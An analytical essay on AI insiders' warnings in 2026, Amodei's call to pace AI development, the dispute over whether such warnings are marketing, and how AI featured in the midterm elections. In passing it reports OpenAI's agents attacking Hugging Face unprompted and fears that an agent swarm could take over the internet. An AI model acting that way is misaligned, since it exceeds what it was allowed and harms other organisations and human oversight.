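On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." (quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, 2026).

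Two team leaders still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but the endorsement from key staff who had stayed was new, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Coxon's posts soon had more than 100 million views, Ghaffary reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. Fewer people than that read the posts, and the number of views does not show how many believed them.

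On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

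1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also said that training would continue more slowly, which is much less than the worldwide ban MIRI wants.

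Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with Anthropic CEO Amodei the same day. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). President Trump responded the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising things that he said won't happen, and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (*Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, Associated Press, 2026). On 14 September he called the warnings a hoax.

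The warnings differed in how much they gave people to do. Coxon addressed his closing appeal to researchers at the AI companies, and Hubinger offered no remedy. According to Witte's account of fear appeals, ordinary readers of those posts had good reason to turn their attention elsewhere. Amodei described a remedy, but only companies and governments could carry it out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the risk depends on what developers and societies choose. That is a message about efficacy, although it leaves individuals little to do except vote.

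### What an insider can know

Coxon could hear what his colleagues said in private, so he is a good source for the claim that they are afraid. Hubinger is in a good position to know whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence. But their estimates of what a superintelligence would do are forecasts, because neither has seen one, and Hubinger himself thought the risk from present models was low. His figure was not new. Nolan notes that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

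How much a warning should change a listener's belief depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious. A company would be 90% likely to issue a warning if the danger were serious, and 60% likely even if it were not, because warnings attract attention and investors. The company's warning should raise the listener's belief to (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or 27%. Now suppose a researcher would be 10% likely to resign in protest if the danger were serious and 2% likely if it were not. The resignation should raise the listener's belief from 20% to (0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02), or 56%.

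These numbers are invented, and the second calculation is too generous because nobody singled out Coxon in advance. If 1,000 researchers each had a 2% chance of resigning needlessly, about 20 would do so, and the public would hear from whichever of them wrote the most striking post. Agreement among many insiders is harder to explain this way. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* reports that more than 1,000 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei, signed a petition in July asking the American government to help pace the development of automated AI.

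Even so, the views of a thousand signers are not independent of each other. People who already feared superintelligence were more likely to take a job at Anthropic, which presents itself as the company most concerned with safety, and employees talk to each other at work. Marks described senior staff as more worried, which could be because they know more or because worried people founded the company and promoted others who agreed with them.

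VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". They also thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen models that the public had not, which was a reasonable balance for journalists. The Hugging Face attack was easier to appraise, because the victim was another company and Amodei could point to an investigation by METR, an outside evaluator. Communicators who want sceptics to listen can start with that incident, since believing it requires much less trust in anyone's sincerity.

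### Why danger might sell

Critics have long charged that warnings are marketing, and Coxon anticipated this by writing that his was "not a marketing stunt". The charge is stronger when it doesn't depend on the crude claim that the speakers are lying. They may be entirely sincere, and a company can still gain in several ways from the fear it spreads.

Anyone who warns that AI could take over the internet is also claiming that it is extraordinarily capable. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing in June, at a valuation that Nolan reports could approach $2 trillion. Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was also boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Investors will buy shares based on that forecast only if they think AI can do a large part of the world's work, which someone who believes Amodei's warning already thinks.

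Fear can also create demand for a remedy. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, accused AI companies of feeding fears about cybersecurity to sell protection. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could 'Outrun Our Ability to Understand and Control'*. Huang has a commercial interest too, because a slowdown in AI would probably reduce orders for Nvidia's chips.

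Rules can protect the companies already ahead. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, described Amodei's call as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to burden newer rivals. A start-up may not be able to afford the team of evaluators that a trillion-dollar company can easily pay for. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

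This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to invent a danger. An AI company's employees sincerely hold many different opinions, and the company has less reason to discourage the frightening ones if they also make its product sound powerful. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects that the industry should not set its own pace. That objection applies even if the concern is sincere.

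### What warnings cost

The usual reply is that no sensible marketing department would choose this message. Coxon accused his employer of gambling with people's lives, and a bank that reads this may hesitate to give Anthropic's software access to its accounts. Warnings also make government intervention more likely. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks in June because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The company must have lost sales, though an investor could have taken the ban as official confirmation that the models were powerful.

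Trump mockingly asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented", would bankrupt them. This was unintentionally the companies' best argument, because greed cannot explain why they would want rules that would ruin them. Sacks's charge, by contrast, assumes that rules would help the companies. Both men could be right if the companies expect mild rules and would fight strong ones, so how they respond to a strict bill would be better evidence of their motives than any essay.

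Their conduct so far is mixed. Altman told *Fortune* that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Such a delay would be expensive, which counts against the view that his warnings are only advertising. But three days before the interview appeared, Nolan had reported that the listing had already slipped towards next year, so safety may not have been the only reason. Sacks proposed a simpler test: companies frightened by their own models should stop building them, since they need no one's permission to stop. Amodei answers that the second and third steps need other companies and governments to act as well, and that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. This answer is sound for a general slowdown, but it does not explain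 why a company could not hold back one particular model.

The charge that these warnings are marketing is probably better at explaining why companies tolerate them, and when they issue them, than why their researchers believe them. It also doesn't show how large the danger is, because AI companies may have a financial interest in saying that AI is dangerous and could still be right.

People therefore interpreted the same essay in different ways. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes interpretations ranging from a ploy to promote Anthropic's shares to a proposal far too weak for the danger. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the essay as an American attempt to hold back China's AI. Trump complained that a slowdown would give away America's lead over China.

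### Cues from party leaders

Most people cannot judge claims about self-improving AI for themselves, so many rely on party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders about where its supporters should stand. By mid-September the cues were fairly clear. Trump told Republicans that a "SICK conspiracy" was at work against AI and data centres. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some guardrails but said that nobody needed to panic and that America must not lose its edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted decisive action to slow AI development.

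Trump assured people that robots would not take over the world, but otherwise said little about whether Amodei's argument was correct and mostly attacked the people making it. For listeners who trust Trump, these attacks may be enough to discredit the argument, because they turn the insiders' expertise into a reason for suspicion. Kahan's work on cultural cognition would suggest the same. The views of the parties' voters diverged during 2026, but Democratic leaders were also giving cues, so the polls cannot show which voters were following which leaders.

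A survey experiment could separate the speaker's effect from the argument's. Researchers would give randomly chosen Republicans and Democrats the same paragraph about the Hugging Face attack, signed by Amodei, a Republican senator, a trade union leader or nobody. Half of each group would also read Trump's reply. If the senator's name made Republicans more worried and Amodei's did not, campaigners would know they need different messengers more than different wording. If Trump's reply cancelled the effect of every signature, changing the messenger would help little.

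Republican voters were also hearing from other people on their own side. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who argued in November 2025 that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because an adviser from the technology industry had shaped it. Toscano wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and campaigners for child safety. Republicans may find a warning from one of those groups harder to dismiss as a conspiracy than one from a San Francisco executive.

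### Electricity bills and children against China

Candidates began campaigning on AI long before Coxon resigned, mostly about harms that affected voters directly. In the off-year elections of November 2025, several Democrats demanded that companies pay more for the energy their data centres use. Weigel observes that this fitted the party's general message about the cost of living. Criticism of chatbots that gave children dangerous advice reminded Democrats of their fight against tobacco companies in the 1990s. Birnbaum and Allison write in *Data centres to deepfakes* that by June 2026, voters feared for their jobs and blamed AI for electricity bills that had risen by as much as 267% in places.

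Human control of AI also came up, often alongside jobs. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told Birnbaum and Allison that one could hardly make a better bogeyman than robots taking over and people losing their work. In September, Barack Obama advised his party to present a plan for safety, a plan to protect children, and concrete answers about where jobs would go. He was in effect recommending several of the frames that Trippenbach and colleagues had tested, and he did not ask candidates to lead with extinction.

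The industry's allies talked about growth, innovation and China. Their largest group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* describes its first two television advertisements. One promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a supporter of "American technology investment" to defeat China, and did not mention AI. The other attacked Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. The advertisement said the law would crush innovation, eliminate jobs in New York and "fail to keep people safe". Jobs and safety were its opponents' themes, which suggests that its makers did not expect the appeal to innovation to be enough to persuade voters.

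### Who paid, and who won

Leading the Future's main backers were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its chief rival, Public First Action, wants stricter safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Voters who suspected that the two sides represented two competing companies would have been partly right.

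Donors' spending also did not always match their words. Altman endorsed a slowdown while OpenAI's president, Brockman, was financing candidates who wanted lighter rules, although Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million donation in September. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). He may have had many reasons besides AI for that spending.

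| Candidate | AI money or message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober, Texas, House primary | About $748,000 from a Leading the Future affiliate | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina, House primary | About $1.6 million from a Public First affiliate | Won |
| Alex Bores, New York, House primary | Millions spent against him by a Leading the Future affiliate; support from a Public First affiliate | Lost |
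| Darline Graham, South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from a group linked to Leading the Future | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina, House | About $509,000 from a Leading the Future affiliate | Won primary, lost in November |
| Aaron Flint, Montana, House | Over $500,000 from a Leading the Future affiliate; over $1 million against him from the Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Sherrod Brown, Ohio, Senate | Campaigned on unease about data centres | Won |
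| Gina Hinojosa, Texas, governor | Campaigned on unease about data centres | Won |

The primaries are a poor test of either message. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* noted in March that Leading the Future was backing candidates who were going to win anyway and then claiming the victories, while Public First spent its money on closer races. Becoming the industry's first target initially helped Bores by drawing attention to him when he was far from the front of a crowded field, but the attacks continued for months and he lost. Industry spending can therefore still defeat a candidate identified with AI safety, even in a Democratic primary in New York.

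Both networks largely withdrew before November. According to an analysis by The Intercept, summarised in HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), they had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Accounts conflict on which competitive races Leading the Future entered. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer calls South Carolina the only one. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* adds the defeats of Buckhout and Flint. The disagreement may partly reflect timing, since the group's affiliate had bought its advertisements for Buckhout by her March primary.

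Graham's defeat was the most striking, since Trump had won the state by 18 points. The winner, Annie Andrews, campaigned for phone-free schools and better protection of children online. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated at all in places where it needed to. This is a telling admission from a Republican, but it is one lobbyist's impression, and Republicans were losing that night for many other reasons.

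### Did AI win votes?

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-author of a bill on advanced AI, calls it "obvious" in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that candidates who promised rules on AI won. Hashim also expects strong AI laws to follow but disagrees about the cause, writing that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

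The surveys can be quoted for either view. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, cites an October poll in which under 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In exit polls, however, 55% of voters in Ohio and 57% in Texas called them a crucial or major factor. The October question allowed only one answer, whereas voters in the exit polls could name prices, corruption and AI together. Voters who called AI a major factor were more likely to back Democrats, but people who had already decided to vote Democratic may just have been agreeing with another criticism of Republicans.

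Almost all the winners who had campaigned against the AI industry were Democrats, in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere. Finding out whether the message helped would require comparing their gains since 2024 with those of Democrats in similar districts who hardly mentioned AI. Even the clearest contests are hard to interpret. Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott in Texas after campaigning on data centres, but Abbott had himself frozen new data centre connections to the state's grid in August.

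Ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding only on data centres. Trahan counts more than 40 local measures in ten states, with voters choosing limits in all but one. Cato objects that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only required approvals or changed zoning rules. Opponents also tend to be organised already in places that hold such votes. The results show that a message about a nearby data centre can win at the polls, but they provide very little evidence about how voters would respond to a message about extinction.

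The effect of the September warnings is even harder to isolate. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. Two days later, Anthropic announced that it had stopped attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons. The Hugging Face attack was still in the news, campaign advertisements were running, and Trump replied to Amodei within a day. Anyone who grew more worried that month could have been reacting to any of these events.

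The warnings may have influenced lawmakers more directly. Trahan is rewriting her bill to give independent evaluators "embedded access" to the largest AI companies, which is close to Amodei's first step. She attributes the changes, however, to feedback from many groups and to rapidly changing risks. Politicians also act on their own explanations of election results, whether or not they are correct. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), published three weeks before the vote, the telecoms expert Blair Levin predicted that everyone in politics would conclude that the revolt against AI was real if Brown won in Ohio and Abbott lost in Texas, both of which happened.
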